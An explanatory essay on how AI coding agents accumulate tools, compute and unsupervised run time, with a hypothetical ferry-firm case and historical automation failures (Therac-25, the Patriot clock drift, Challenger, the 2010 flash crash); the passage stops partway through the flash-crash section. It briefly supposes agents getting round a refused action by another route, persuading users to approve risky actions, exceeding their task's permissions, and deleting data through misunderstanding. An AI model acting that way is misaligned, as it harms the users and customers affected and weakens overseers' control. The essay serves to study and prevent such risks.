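# Why AI systems are given more tools, compute and run time, and how this escalates without a plan

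## What an AI agent is given, and why its users want to give it more

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task by using tools in a loop, choosing each action based on the results of the last. A tool is any function the model can call to read or change something outside itself, such as a command line, a browser, a database or a mailbox. The best-known agents write software. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex can both work on a programmer's computer, where they read and edit a project's files and run the resulting code. Other agents file expenses, sort email or answer customers.

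In practice, several people decide what an AI agent may access, how much processing power it may use and how long it may work before a person checks on it. They decide at different times and for different reasons, and may never see one another's decisions. Unplanned escalation is the growth in what an agent can do or affect when many separate decisions give it more and nobody decides how much it should have in total.

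### The loop

A language model by itself only produces text. An ordinary program wrapped around it, which developers call the harness, turns it into an agent. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the cycle for OpenAI's Codex. With the permission check included, it runs like this:

1. The harness assembles a prompt from the user's request, a list of the available tools and a description of what the agent may do.
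2. The model returns either a final answer or a request for a tool call, for instance to list the files in a folder.
3. The harness checks the request against the permissions, which are the rules and credentials that decide what actions the system can carry out. It then runs the call, refuses it or stops to ask the user.
4. The harness adds the result to the prompt and sends the whole thing to the model again.

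The cycle ends when the model returns an answer without a tool call. One message from the user can set off hundreds of calls before then.

Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* describes a user asking an agent to fix the failing tests in one file. The model requests a test run, which shows three failures. It reads the file and its tests, edits the file and runs the tests again. All three pass, and the model reports that it has fixed the bug. The model chooses every tool based on the user's one-line request, though the user's settings decide whether each call can run. When a setting blocks a call, the model receives a rejection message and typically tries a different approach or reports that it cannot go on. Anthropic's toolkit for building agents doesn't limit turns or spending unless the developer sets a limit, although Anthropic recommends a budget for agents in real use.

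### Tools, compute and run time

Permissions, and the tools they open up, determine what an agent can affect. Claude Code can run any command that its user could run from the terminal, according to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*. It saves a copy of each file before editing it, so the user can undo the edit. No such copy exists for a remote database or a live website. Moving from a programmer's files to the company's running systems is therefore a bigger step than it looks, because the user can no longer count on being able to undo the agent's mistakes, even though the loop and perhaps the tool are the same.

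A sandbox is a restricted environment that limits which files, networks and programs an agent can reach, but it may not cover everything. Bolin notes that Codex applies its sandbox only to its own command-line tool, and that tools from outside servers have to enforce their own limits. A user who connects a new tool can therefore widen the agent's reach without changing the sandbox setting.

Compute is the processing power a system may use, including the number of copies that run at once. More compute lets a system reason longer before each step or run more agents side by side. Claude Code can start hundreds of agents in a single workflow, according to Anthropic's user guide *Loop engineering*. Extra copies multiply the access the first one had without adding new kinds, and they are harder for people to follow. Anthropic acknowledges this difficulty in *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026)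 for agents that hand parts of a task to other agents.

Run time is how long a system works before it stops or a person steps in. A longer run means more actions between human checks, and it can also cause the agent to lose instructions. A model can take in only so much text at once, so the harness condenses the earlier part of a long session into a summary, and Anthropic warns that detailed instructions from early on may be left out. An agent in its sixth hour may be working without a rule that its user typed in the first. Anthropic recommends putting standing rules in a separate file.

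A rough calculation combines the three. If *c* copies each take *r* actions an hour and nobody checks for *t* hours, then *N = c × r × t* actions go unreviewed. One agent making 60 calls an hour, with a person checking every ten minutes, makes ten unreviewed calls between checks. Ten agents working at the same pace over an eight-hour night make 4,800. The expected harm is about *N × p × d*, where *p* is the chance that an action goes wrong and no safeguard stops it, and *d* is the average damage when that happens. Permissions mostly affect *d*. The calculation makes the situation look better than it is in one respect, because copies of one model under the same instructions are likely to make the same mistake together. But it shows that the effects of the grants multiply, which is easy to miss when the grants come months apart.

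### Degrees of oversight

Oversight is people's ability to notice what a system does, judge it, and stop or reverse it in time. In the closest form, the harness prompts the user to allow or refuse each action before it happens. Auto-approve is looser: actions go ahead without approval, and the user watches and interrupts if something looks wrong. Oversight is looser still when the user reads the finished work the next morning.

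*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines levels of autonomy by the role left to the user. An operator does the planning and calls on the agent for help. A collaborator shares the work and can take over the agent's part at any time. A consultant gives preferences and direction while the agent leads. An approver hears from the agent only when it is stuck or about to do something consequential. An observer can read the logs and press an emergency off-switch. The word "approver" is slightly misleading, since someone who approves every action controls the agent much more closely than this role does. An older ten-level scale of automation, quoted in VentureBeat's *We keep talking about AI agents*, includes a level at which the human has a limited time to veto, and a much higher one at which the computer informs the human only if it decides to.

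Feng and colleagues' main claim is that an agent's level of autonomy is a design decision. A very capable agent can still consult its user before every step. Access to more tools does not by itself make an agent more autonomous either. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* describes one agent that has only a calculator but runs unsupervised in the background all day, and another that has many tools but keeps asking for feedback.

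In current products, users choose the level from a menu. OpenAI's *Sandbox* distinguishes the boundary around Codex from the policy on when it must ask to cross that boundary, and a user can switch off either or both. Anthropic's permission modes for Claude Code range from asking before most consequential actions, through letting edits go ahead for later review, to skipping nearly all checks. In another mode, "auto", a second model called the classifier reviews actions in the user's place. In February 2026 Claude Code still asked the user to approve each action by default, but by late 2026 the default for interactive sessions was auto mode. A classifier can block a bad command while the programmer is asleep, but it is still a substitute for oversight in the sense above, because no person notices or judges anything. Anthropic cautions that the mode does not guarantee safety.

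### An invented case

A hypothetical firm of thirty people runs booking software for ferry companies. In March its programmers install a coding assistant with read-only access, and they like how it explains old code that nobody on the current staff wrote. By April they are tired of copying its suggestions by hand, which wastes time and adds typing errors, so the team leader lets it edit files. The risk is small because a colleague reviews every change before release and the programmers can undo any change from the version history.

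In June the engineers find a fault that occurs only with real bookings. At eleven at night the engineer on call gives the assistant a credential for the live database so that it can look at the records. The only credential available can write as well as read, and making a more limited one would mean waking a colleague. The assistant finds the cause in twenty minutes while the engineer watches every query. The credential stays in the settings file in case it is needed again.

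In July the firm has to upgrade several hundred outdated components, which mostly means waiting for tests to run. An approval prompt at 2 a.m. would stop the work until morning, so another programmer turns on auto-approve and goes home. The upgrade works, and overnight runs become routine. In September a manager who has seen the assistant handle small bugs well has two hundred of them to clear and pays for ten copies, which all start from the same settings file.

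By autumn, ten agents work through the night while nobody is awake, and each can alter or delete the bookings of people who are about to board a ferry. The firm would have refused this if someone had proposed it all at once in March, but nobody did. Instead, four people each made a decision they could defend, and later decisions removed the conditions that had justified earlier ones. The credential was safe in June because an engineer watched every query, but the engineer stopped doing so in July. The manager in September may not have known that the credential existed.

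Computer security has an old rule against this, called least privilege. Every program and every user should operate with the smallest set of privileges that the job requires. Saltzer and Schroeder gave this definition in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), and they thought the rule's main benefit was to limit the damage from accidents and errors. Saltzer had credited the rule to David J. Edwards of the US National Security Agency in *The "Principle of Least Privilege" and Multics* (1973), a note on an early shared operating system. An agent that holds or uses more permission than its task requires is over-privileged, as the ferry firm's assistant was from June onwards.

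The rule is harder to apply to an agent than to the programs of 1975 because it refers to "the job". A payroll program has one job, but a coding assistant may have a different one every twenty minutes, so its users are tempted to give it a single set of permissions that covers whatever all those jobs might need.

### Four links

The general argument that the ferry case illustrates has four links, and it needs all of them:

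1. People find an agent useful, and so come under pressure to grant it more.
2. Grants accumulate, and people seldom withdraw them.
3. Oversight does not grow in step.
4. When the agent then does something nobody foresaw, it does more harm.

The usefulness of coding agents is hard to dispute. Anthropic's economic researchers studied about 400,000 Claude Code sessions up to April 2026 and put average use at 20 hours a week. They also found that the share of GitHub projects with coding-agent activity had more than doubled since late 2025. Anthropic openly encourages users to delegate more. In *Loop engineering*, it tells readers to find a task where they are the bottleneck and ask which piece they could hand off. They can hand off the check on the work, then the decision when to stop, the trigger that starts a run and finally the prompt. These are also the points at which a person would have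 been looking. Because Anthropic sells the product, the guide is better evidence of what a vendor encourages than of what users would do unprompted. It also recommends caps, small pilots and attention to where an agent over-reaches.

Permissions tend to accumulate because a missing one stops the work and someone soon complains, while an unneeded one causes no obvious problem. Saltzer and Schroeder made a similar point about access rules: people quickly detect a mistake that refuses access, but one that allows it may go unnoticed in normal use. Tight limits also take effort to maintain because, as Anthropic's engineers observe of sandboxes, each new capability has to be configured. Designers can counter this tendency with good defaults. Claude Code ignores the setting that bypasses permission checks when it is in a project's own settings file, and OpenAI suggests narrow rules for particular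 commands where a user might otherwise allow everything. How much such defaults reduce accumulation in practice would have to be measured.

The link between access and oversight is the most disputed of the four. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), experienced users auto-approved all actions about twice as often as newcomers, but they also interrupted the agent more. Anthropic concludes that users don't need to approve every action to oversee an agent effectively, as long as they can intervene when it matters. This is plausible when the user is at a desk, but not when the agent runs overnight and nobody is there to interrupt it.

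Government agencies are more worried. Six of them, from the United States, Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, have issued joint guidance on agents. When it came out, CISA (2026), the American civilian cyber agency, linked agents' autonomy and interconnectedness to "accountability gaps" and to privilege escalation, in which a program gains more access than its owner intended. The guidance itself, Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), lists privilege first among five kinds of risk. The International AI Safety Report 2026, as summarised in Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, likewise predicts that greater autonomy will make it harder for people to step in before a failure does harm. These are expert judgements about where the danger lies, and they don't measure whether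 oversight has fallen behind.

The last link is nearly plain arithmetic, but it assumes that *p* does not fall fast enough to offset the rest. Better models might make fewer mistakes. But unreviewed actions rose 480-fold in the calculation above, so the error rate would have to fall by the same factor just to keep the number of mistakes level, even without counting the wider permissions. Most of what agents do is harmless, however. When Anthropic had a model classify nearly a million tool calls, only 0.8% appeared irreversible. If irreversible actions were spread evenly, a night of 4,800 actions would still include 38 of them. They surely aren't spread evenly, and many will be no worse than an email to a customer.

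### Why the argument does not need an AI that seeks power

A separate body of work concerns AI systems that might seek power of their own accord by acquiring access or resources, which help with almost any goal. The four links do not depend on this, because people do all the granting and a misunderstanding is enough to cause the harm. Anthropic says of its own agents that less human oversight leaves more room for them to misread what a user intended. Suppose someone at the ferry firm asks the assistant to clear out the test bookings, and it deletes every booking with a price of zero, including those for infants, who travel free. In June the engineer would have seen the query and stopped it, but by September ten copies of the assistant could finish the deletions before anyone checked.

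The two problems can be hard to tell apart from an agent's log. An agent that tries another route after a refusal may only be persisting with its task, or it may be seeking wider access for its own sake. The two problems can also occur together. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* suggests that a misaligned agent, one whose objective runs against its user's, could gradually persuade an inattentive user to approve risky actions. At the ferry firm, the agent would need to do little persuading, because the credential is already in the settings file and nobody is reading the prompts.

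## 1983 to 1997: two early accidents, and research on why safeguards are relaxed

The ferry firm gave up a safeguard that had been working, and then let its system run for longer with nobody watching. People made both mistakes before AI was involved. In the 1980s a Canadian manufacturer built a radiation machine without many of its predecessor's physical safeguards, because it trusted software to replace them. In 1991 an American missile battery ran for about a hundred hours on software meant to run for only a few. Engineers traced both accidents to small programming faults, which did so much harm because of how much people had entrusted to the software and how long they had let it run.

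The researchers Lisanne Bainbridge, Jens Rasmussen and Diane Vaughan proposed explanations of how people come to rely too much on automation or let their safeguards weaken. None of them based an explanation on either accident, so the two accidents are a reasonable test of their ideas.

### The Therac-25 and its missing interlocks

The Therac-25 treated cancer with electrons or X-rays. Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a state-owned company, brought it to market in late 1982. For shallow tumours, magnets spread a weak electron beam over the area. For deeper ones, the machine fired a beam about 100 times stronger into a target to produce X-rays. A filter then evened out the X-rays and absorbed much of their energy. A turntable had to move the right parts for each mode into place before the beam came on. If the strong beam came on with the turntable in the wrong position, the patient got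 a massive overdose.

An interlock is a device or check that prevents a dangerous action whatever the software commands. The earlier Therac-20 had mechanical interlocks and separate protective circuits, and it could work without its computer, which was there only for convenience. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) explains that AECL designed the Therac-25 around the computer and chose not to include all of that hardware. Leveson and Turner think companies make this choice because they believe hardware backups aren't worth the expense, or because they trust software more. The Therac-25's safety depended almost entirely on a program that one person had written over several years, partly by reusing routines from the older machines.

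AECL's March 1983 safety analysis excluded programming errors. It put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at one in a hundred billion, without justifying the number.

Between June 1985 and January 1987, the eleven machines in use gave six patients massive overdoses. The clinics measured absorbed radiation in rads, and an ordinary single treatment is about 200 rads.

| Date | Clinic | Estimated dose in rads | AECL's first response |
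|---|---|---|---|
| June 1985 | Marietta, Georgia | One or two doses of 15,000 to 20,000 | Told the hospital physicist that the fault he suspected was impossible |
| July 1985 | Hamilton, Ontario | 13,000 to 17,000 | Blamed a position switch and modified the switches |
| December 1985 | Yakima, Washington | Unknown | Wrote that neither the machine nor its operator could have caused the injury |
| March 1986 | Tyler, Texas | 16,500 to 25,000 | Could not reproduce the fault and suggested an electrical problem |
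| April 1986 | Tyler, Texas | About 25,000 in AECL's own later test | Reproduced the fault after the hospital physicist explained how |
| January 1987 | Yakima, Washington | 8,000 to 10,000 | Checked the hardware for a week, then found a second software fault |

Both Tyler patients died of their overdoses. The second Yakima patient, who already had terminal cancer, died of complications related to his overdose. The woman in Marietta lost a breast and the use of her arm. The dose estimates are rough, because clinics that simulated the faults afterwards got very different results. Leveson notes in *Medical Devices* that no official body investigated the accidents. The account therefore rests on lawsuits, letters and regulators' files, and has gaps on how AECL developed and tested the software.

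### Eight seconds at the keyboard

The fault behind the Tyler overdoses was a race condition, an error that appears only when two processes running side by side finish in an unlucky order. Leveson and Turner reconstruct it from AECL's own description:

1. The operator types "x" for X-ray, fills in the other values and moves the cursor to the bottom of the screen. The program records that data entry is complete.
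2. One routine looks up the beam settings for X-rays and begins to set the bending magnets, which takes about eight seconds.
3. The program ought to notice any edits made in that time. But it looks for them only while a certain flag is set, and it clears the flag after the first of several short delays.
4. The operator sees that the "x" should have been an "e" for electrons, moves the cursor up, corrects it and returns to the bottom, all within the eight seconds. The screen shows the correction.
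5. Another routine reads the corrected entry and moves the turntable to the electron position. The beam keeps its X-ray settings.
6. Nothing in the program compares the two, and the screen shows that the beam is ready.

The fault occurred only when the operator typed quickly. The Tyler operator was fast because she had done the job for some time, and she often typed "x" by mistake because most treatments used X-rays. On 21 March 1986 she corrected the letter and turned on the beam. The machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54", which the manual did not explain. It also displayed a dose of 6 units, although she had requested 202. This reading was falsely low because the beam had overwhelmed the chambers that measured the dose. She pressed "P" for proceed, as she normally did after a pause. The patient had felt something like an electric shock and was getting up from the table when the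 beam came on again. She could not see or hear him because the video monitor was unplugged that day and the audio monitor was broken.

After the same thing happened to another patient three weeks later, the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, took the machine out of service. He and the operator repeated her keystrokes until they could produce Malfunction 54 at will. As an interim fix, AECL sent clinics a letter telling them to remove the cap from the cursor-up key and tape its contacts open. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected that the letter did not describe the defect or its hazards.

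### The 256th pass

The overdose at Yakima in January 1987 came from different code. While the operator prepared a patient, a routine ran several hundred times and added one to a counter on each pass. A second routine checked the turntable's position only if the counter was not zero. The counter was a single byte, which can hold numbers only up to 255, so every 256th pass returned it to zero. On that pass, Leveson and Turner explain, the program could not detect a turntable in the wrong place.

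The operator had turned the table to the position used for lining up the patient, in which a mirror and an ordinary light take the place of the beam. He gave the "set" command just as the counter rolled over, and the machine fired its full beam with neither the target nor the scanning magnets in the way. AECL repaired the fault by setting the counter to a fixed number on every pass instead of adding one.

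The best evidence of how much the missing hardware mattered came from the older machine, the Therac-20. Frank Borger, a physicist at the University of Chicago, had noticed that his Therac-20 blew fuses and tripped breakers whenever a new class of students started using it, sometimes three times a week. The students made unusual edits at the console, and Borger found that certain sequences of edits triggered the same software fault that had killed the patients in Tyler. On the Therac-20, protective circuits kept the beam from turning on, so the fault was only a nuisance. The circuits had also kept the fault hidden for years, and AECL reused routines from the older programs in the Therac-25, which lacked that hardware.

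### How AECL answered the warnings

After the Hamilton overdose, AECL could not reproduce the failure it suspected and admitted it could not be sure of the cause. It modified the switches anyway, and told hospitals that the analysis showed the machine was now at least 100,000 times safer. A consultant hired by the clinic recommended a sensor, independent of the computer, to confirm the turntable's position. The Canadian radiation regulator asked for the same thing in November 1985. It also asked AECL to make certain malfunctions end the treatment, so that an operator could no longer press "P" to continue. AECL didn't fit the sensor, and it reduced the number of times an operator could press the key from five to three.

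When a patient at Yakima developed a striped burn in December 1985, the staff did not believe that the machine had overdosed her, because AECL had just installed extra safety devices and claimed a safety improvement of five orders of magnitude. They even X-rayed her heating pad to see whether its wires matched the stripes. In February 1986, AECL wrote to them that there had apparently been no similar injuries elsewhere. By then it knew about Hamilton, and Leveson and Turner conclude that some of its administrators must also have known about the lawsuit in Georgia.

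At the time, American rules required manufacturers, but not hospitals, to report serious injuries. The machine's users formed a group to compare experiences and argue for changes, and some clinics added their own interlocks. AECL called one of these interlocks redundant. After the second Yakima accident, the FDA asked AECL to tell clinics to stop routine treatment, and insisted on a hardware interlock for the turntable. The final plan also included a circuit that shuts off the beam after a single excessive pulse, whatever the software is doing. An AECL manager said that the changes planned after the Tyler accidents would have prevented the last overdose, but nine months later AECL had not yet installed them.

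### The Patriot battery at Dhahran

The other accident involved run time. On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile struck an American barracks near Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. Another 97 people were wounded, according to a brief notice in the Los Angeles Times, *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure*. The barracks was defended by a battery of the Patriot system, which uses radar to track incoming aircraft and missiles and launches interceptors at them, but the battery did not fire.

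The US General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, explained the cause in *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992). The Army had designed the Patriot to defend Europe against aircraft flying at up to about twice the speed of sound. It expected a battery to stay in one place for only a few hours and then move to avoid detection. In the Gulf, batteries stood in permanent positions, ran for longer than the designers had planned, and faced Scuds flying at about five times the speed of sound.

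The system's clock counted tenths of a second in whole numbers. To predict where a missile would appear next, the computer had to turn that count into seconds, which means multiplying by 0.1. Binary notation cannot write one tenth exactly, much as decimal notation cannot write one third, and the computer kept only 24 binary digits. Every tick therefore came out about 0.000000095 seconds short. After 100 hours the sum is:

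- 100 hours × 3,600 seconds × 10 ticks = 3,600,000 ticks
- 3,600,000 × 0.000000095 seconds ≈ 0.34 seconds

A clock error of a third of a second mattered because it shifted the region of sky in which the system looked for the missile. After the radar detected an object, the computer calculated this region, called the "range gate", and ignored everything outside it. According to the Patriot's project office, the system would not track a Scud if the gate shifted by more than 50 percent.

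| Hours of continuous running | Clock error in seconds | Shift of the range gate in metres |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

GAO's distances assume a missile travelling at about 2,000 metres a second. Elsewhere GAO gives a Scud's speed as 3,750 miles an hour, which would make the last figure about 575 metres. With either figure, the radar was looking far from the right place.

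On 11 February, two weeks before the attack, the Army's project office received Israeli data that showed a 20 percent shift in the range gate after eight hours. Since the error grows in proportion to time, the data implied a 50 percent shift after about twenty hours, but nobody at the project office calculated this. Officials thought the Israeli case was atypical and assumed that other users did not run their batteries for eight or more hours at a stretch. They still wrote a correction, and released it on 16 February. On 21 February they sent users a message that "very long run times" could shift the range gate, but they did not say how long that was, because they presumed nobody would run a battery long enough to lose its targets. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack, because wartime transport was slow.

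A restart took 60 to 90 seconds and would have set the clock back to zero. The message only had to include a number, such as "restart every eight hours". The Army might have found the problem sooner with portable data recorders, which were its best means of learning how long runs affected its own batteries. US commanders had decided against using them because they feared a recorder might shut a system down unexpectedly.

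### Bainbridge: what automation leaves for people to do

Two years before the first Therac-25 overdose, Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation* that automation can make the operator's job harder. The paper deals mainly with industrial plants and aircraft cockpits. Designers automate what they know how to automate and leave the rest to people, so the operator has to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails.

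Taking over is difficult because skills fade without use. A person who has spent months watching a process may no longer be able to control it smoothly, and has to do so when something has gone wrong and the usual actions will not work. They also lack context. Operators who ran plants by hand would come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone responding to a sudden alarm does not have that time, and neither does a programmer who is woken at 3 a.m. by a failed overnight run and must repair code that an agent wrote.

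Watching is no easier. Experiments on vigilance had shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep up visual attention for more than about half an hour when little happens. Managers can make operators write down readings, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. If the computer is there because it decides faster and better than a person, the operator cannot check its decisions as it makes them and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Bainbridge calls this "an impossible task". The most successful systems, which rarely need a person to intervene, may therefore need the most spending on training.

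Bainbridge's remedies include practice on simulators, a period of manual control in each shift, and automatic shutdown where stopping is cheap. Bainbridge also argues that automatic systems should "fail obviously", because an automatic controller can compensate for a growing fault and so hide it until the fault is out of control.

The Therac-25 accidents fit the point about the impossible task. The Tyler operator had to use the machine's own display to judge whether it was working, and the display showed an underdose. The points about lack of events and loss of skill do not fit. One clinic had about 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days, and an operator testified that she had become insensitive to them. The Tyler operator was still skilled, since her speed exposed the fault. The Patriot fits the advice about obvious failure very well, because its range gate drifted away from the target by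 a few metres an hour. GAO says little about the crew, so we can't tell how attentive they were, but attention would not have helped them much, because they needed to know the limit on run time.

### Automation bias, or reasonable trust

Psychologists now call people's tendency to accept an automated system's output instead of checking for themselves automation bias. People may follow a wrong instruction from the system, or overlook a problem because the system gave no alert. Unlike the vigilance problem, automation bias does not depend on hours of boredom. In Marietta, the patient told the technician as soon as he came in that she had been burned, and he replied that it wasn't possible.

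"Bias" may not always be the right word. The Tyler operator had learned in training that there were so many safety mechanisms that an overdose was virtually impossible, and the staff at Yakima had AECL's written assurance that there had been no similar injuries. Their trust was sensible given what they had been told, but the information was wrong. This affects the remedy. An employer can try to train people to be more sceptical if their judgement is at fault, but people who are judging well on bad information need an independent source, such as a sensor that does not report through the software it is meant to check.

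Recent work also casts some doubt on the usual remedies. *The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) uses "irony" in Bainbridge's sense, for a solution that worsens the problem it was supposed to reduce. It applies the term to human factors, the discipline that fits machines and work to people, and to that discipline's reliance on training, procedures, design and further automation. The new switches at Yakima are a clear example, because knowing about them helped lead the staff to rule out the correct diagnosis.

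Independent checks have also become harder to find. Leveson, looking back at the accidents after thirty years in *The Therac-25*, observes that software often controls the hardware backups that engineers still use. A user who reads only an AI agent's report on its own night's work faces the same difficulty, because a misunderstanding that spoiled the work may well have affected the report too.

### Rasmussen: drifting towards the boundary

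Bainbridge explains why a person at the controls may fail, but not why managers and designers put people in that position. *Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) looks at the whole chain from legislators to operators. Rasmussen had spent decades studying industrial risk at Denmark's Risø National Laboratory.

The model treats work as movement inside a space with three boundaries: bankruptcy, unacceptable workload and unsafe performance. Rules never settle every detail, so people try out small variations in how they do a job. Rasmussen compares these variations to the random movement of molecules in a gas, but they drift in one direction because managers push to lower costs and workers look for ways to save effort. Both pressures move work away from bankruptcy and overwork, and so towards the boundary of safe performance.

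People do not notice because well-designed systems have several layers of defence, so when one person skips a check, the other layers hold and nothing visible happens. How much any one person can safely skip depends on what people in other departments have already skipped, and no one sees the total. Rasmussen illustrates this with the car ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987. The people responsible for its design, loading, passenger numbers and timetable had each economised a little, and the combined effect was that an ordinary slip could cause the accident.

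Rasmussen therefore argues that wider safety margins may not help, because people adapt and use them up. Safety campaigns counter the drift only while they continue. He considers it most promising to find the boundary of safe operation, show it to the people doing the work and let them practise near it.

Both kinds of pressure affected the Therac-25. AECL saved money by omitting interlocks. Operators complained that entering each treatment took too long, so before installing the first unit AECL let them copy values across by pressing the return key, and a quick series of keystrokes replaced careful typing. Pressing the "P" key also spared them a full reset. But there was less drift than Rasmussen's model suggests. The model describes the clinics better than it describes AECL, which omitted the interlocks in a single design decision before any clinic had the machine.

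The explanation about advice fits the Patriot case. The limit was about twenty hours of running, and the Army had the data to calculate it, but nobody told the crew. Effort probably played a part too, since stopping a battery is obviously risky when a missile may arrive at any moment, while running it for one more hour seems safe. This second point is conjecture, because GAO does not explain why the battery stayed on so long.

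### Vaughan: how a warning becomes normal

Rasmussen's workers cannot see how close they are to the boundary. The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied a harder case, in which people saw the warning signs, recorded them and carried on. The space shuttle Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven crew members. Rubber seals called O-rings had failed to stop hot gas from escaping through a joint in one of the booster rockets. NASA had known for years that O-rings were coming back from flights damaged.

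*Targets for Firefighting Safety* (Vaughan, 1997) summarises the findings of a book published the year before. Vaughan found in the archives that NASA's managers had followed every rule for launch decisions, though she had expected to find misconduct. The trouble had started with the first damaged O-ring. The engineers had expected no damage, but after analysing it they concluded that a second ring would hold if the first failed, and they accepted the risk. That decision became the precedent for later ones, and each time they accepted a little more risk. Each decision looked routine on its own, and those who made them did not notice the trend.

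In the normalisation of deviance, an organisation comes to treat a breach of its own safety standard as normal because nothing bad has happened yet. The security researcher Johann Rehberger has since applied the idea to AI products.

Vaughan also shows why the warnings failed. Some were mixed, because several good flights followed a bad one. Others were weak. The worst damage before the disaster came after unusually cold nights, but the engineers could not show that cold was the cause and did not expect such weather again. By mid-1985 the joint was eroding on every flight, and the engineers took this as a sign that they understood it, because it was eroding as they had predicted. Vaughan writes that engineers and managers had together arrived at a view that let them "carry on as if nothing was wrong" (quoted from the book in Times Higher Education's *Risk in the rules*).

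NASA's high standards made matters worse because its culture demanded quantitative evidence for any recommendation, including one to stop a launch. On the night before the Challenger launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against launching below 53°F, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. They did not have enough data to persuade NASA, and at lift-off it was 36°F. In effect, the engineers had to prove that the launch was dangerous, though it would have been safer not to launch until others had proved it safe.

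The operators of the Therac-25 behaved much like the people in Vaughan's book. At Hamilton, the machine stopped after five seconds and indicated that it had given no dose. The operator then pressed "P" four times in a row, which was standard procedure. Hundreds of earlier stops had done no harm. A medical physicist quoted by Leveson and Turner wondered whether the whole profession had been "spoiled by this success".

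NASA's engineers admitted that the damage was real and argued that it was acceptable, whereas AECL denied for months that its machine had injured anyone. It never had to decide whether overdoses were an acceptable risk. AECL lacked a way to follow up reports so that it would recognize a pattern in the second and third injuries, and better risk assessment would not have provided one.

The Patriot case fits this explanation least well. Only two weeks passed between the Israeli data and the attack, hardly enough time for a habit to form. The Army treated the shift as a fault and repaired it. Its mistakes were assuming that it knew how crews used the system and not stating in its message how many hours of running time were too many.

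### Can these explanations predict anything?

A common objection to accounts of this kind is that they explain accidents afterwards much better than they predict them. An investigator who looks back from a disaster for warning signs that people accepted will always find some. But nearly every organisation is under pressure to save money and effort and tolerates small departures from its rules, and most do so without killing anybody. Without a count of the organisations that drifted and came to no harm, nobody can say how much drift raises the risk.

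Vaughan saw part of this problem. Outsiders who knew the outcome saw clear signals where the engineers at the time had seen mixed and weak ones. That is a fair defence of the engineers, but it limits the theory's use as a warning, since people who are normalising a risk cannot tell that they are doing it. Rasmussen's model has a similar weakness. It describes the direction of drift but not its speed, and it provides no general way to measure the distance to the boundary. A proper test would, for example, record how often operators at many clinics override a warning, then check whether the clinics with more overrides go on to have more accidents. Nobody could have run such a test on the Therac-25, because there were only eleven machines and six overdoses.

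The theories do make some conditional predictions. Rasmussen argues that if an organisation removes the immediate trigger of an accident but leaves the conditions alone, something else will cause another. AECL changed the switches after the Hamilton accident, but the editing fault then injured two people in Tyler. AECL disabled a key in response, but the counter overflow then caused another overdose in Yakima. The overdoses stopped only after AECL added hardware that did not depend on finding every fault.

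The loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003 was a rough test of Vaughan's account. Foam struck the shuttle's wing at launch, and the damage destroyed it on re-entry. The accident board's findings were similar to those on Challenger. This gives her account some support, but less than it first appears to, because Vaughan testified before the board and then joined its research staff, where she helped write the comparison of the two accidents. Her theory had also not specified when the next accident would happen or which part would fail.

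The most useful forecasts in these cases were much narrower than the theories of organisations and did not depend on them. In 1985, before anyone had died in Tyler, a consultant and a regulator both asked AECL for an independent check on the turntable. In February 1991 the Army could have worked out the twenty-hour limit by extending a straight line. The theories are better at explaining why AECL could set the request aside, and why a message about long run times could go out without giving a number of hours.

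## 2010 to 2025: automated systems that acted faster or more widely than people could check

A faulty Therac-25 could injure only the patient on its table. Companies and governments have since adopted software that can affect many more people at once. Programs trade on stock exchanges, move the tails of airliners, send debt notices to welfare recipients and update the internet addresses of large online services. In five failures between 2010 and 2025, such programs acted too fast, or affected too many people, for anyone to check what they were doing. All five followed fixed rules that people had written, so none was an AI agent. Official investigators published findings on four of the failures, and the company responsible explained the fifth.

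### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of thirty large American companies, fell nearly 1,000 points within minutes and then recovered, according to FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe*. The American regulators for share trading and futures, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), investigated together. The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* lists the joint findings they released on 30 September 2010.

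The regulators concluded that a single investment firm had triggered the crash. To protect its large share portfolio against further falls, the firm set out to sell 75,000 E-mini futures, contracts whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. The sale was worth $4.1 billion, according to Can Turtles Fly's *Flash Crash report released* (2010). The firm used a program rather than giving the job to a broker or managing it by hand. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* explains that the program sold 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. The sale took about 20 minutes. The joint report notes that the firm had once spent more than five hours on a sale of this size, using a mix of manual trading and programs that took price and time into account.

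The program saved the firm effort, and the 9 percent rule was sensible in ordinary conditions. A seller who accounts for a small share of trading should not move the price much, and the program would slow down when the market was quiet. But the rule relied on high trading volume meaning that there were plenty of buyers. Many of the buyers that afternoon were high-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second and avoid holding much. They resold the contracts to each other. According to the joint report, in one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. Each resale added to the volume, which made the program sell more.

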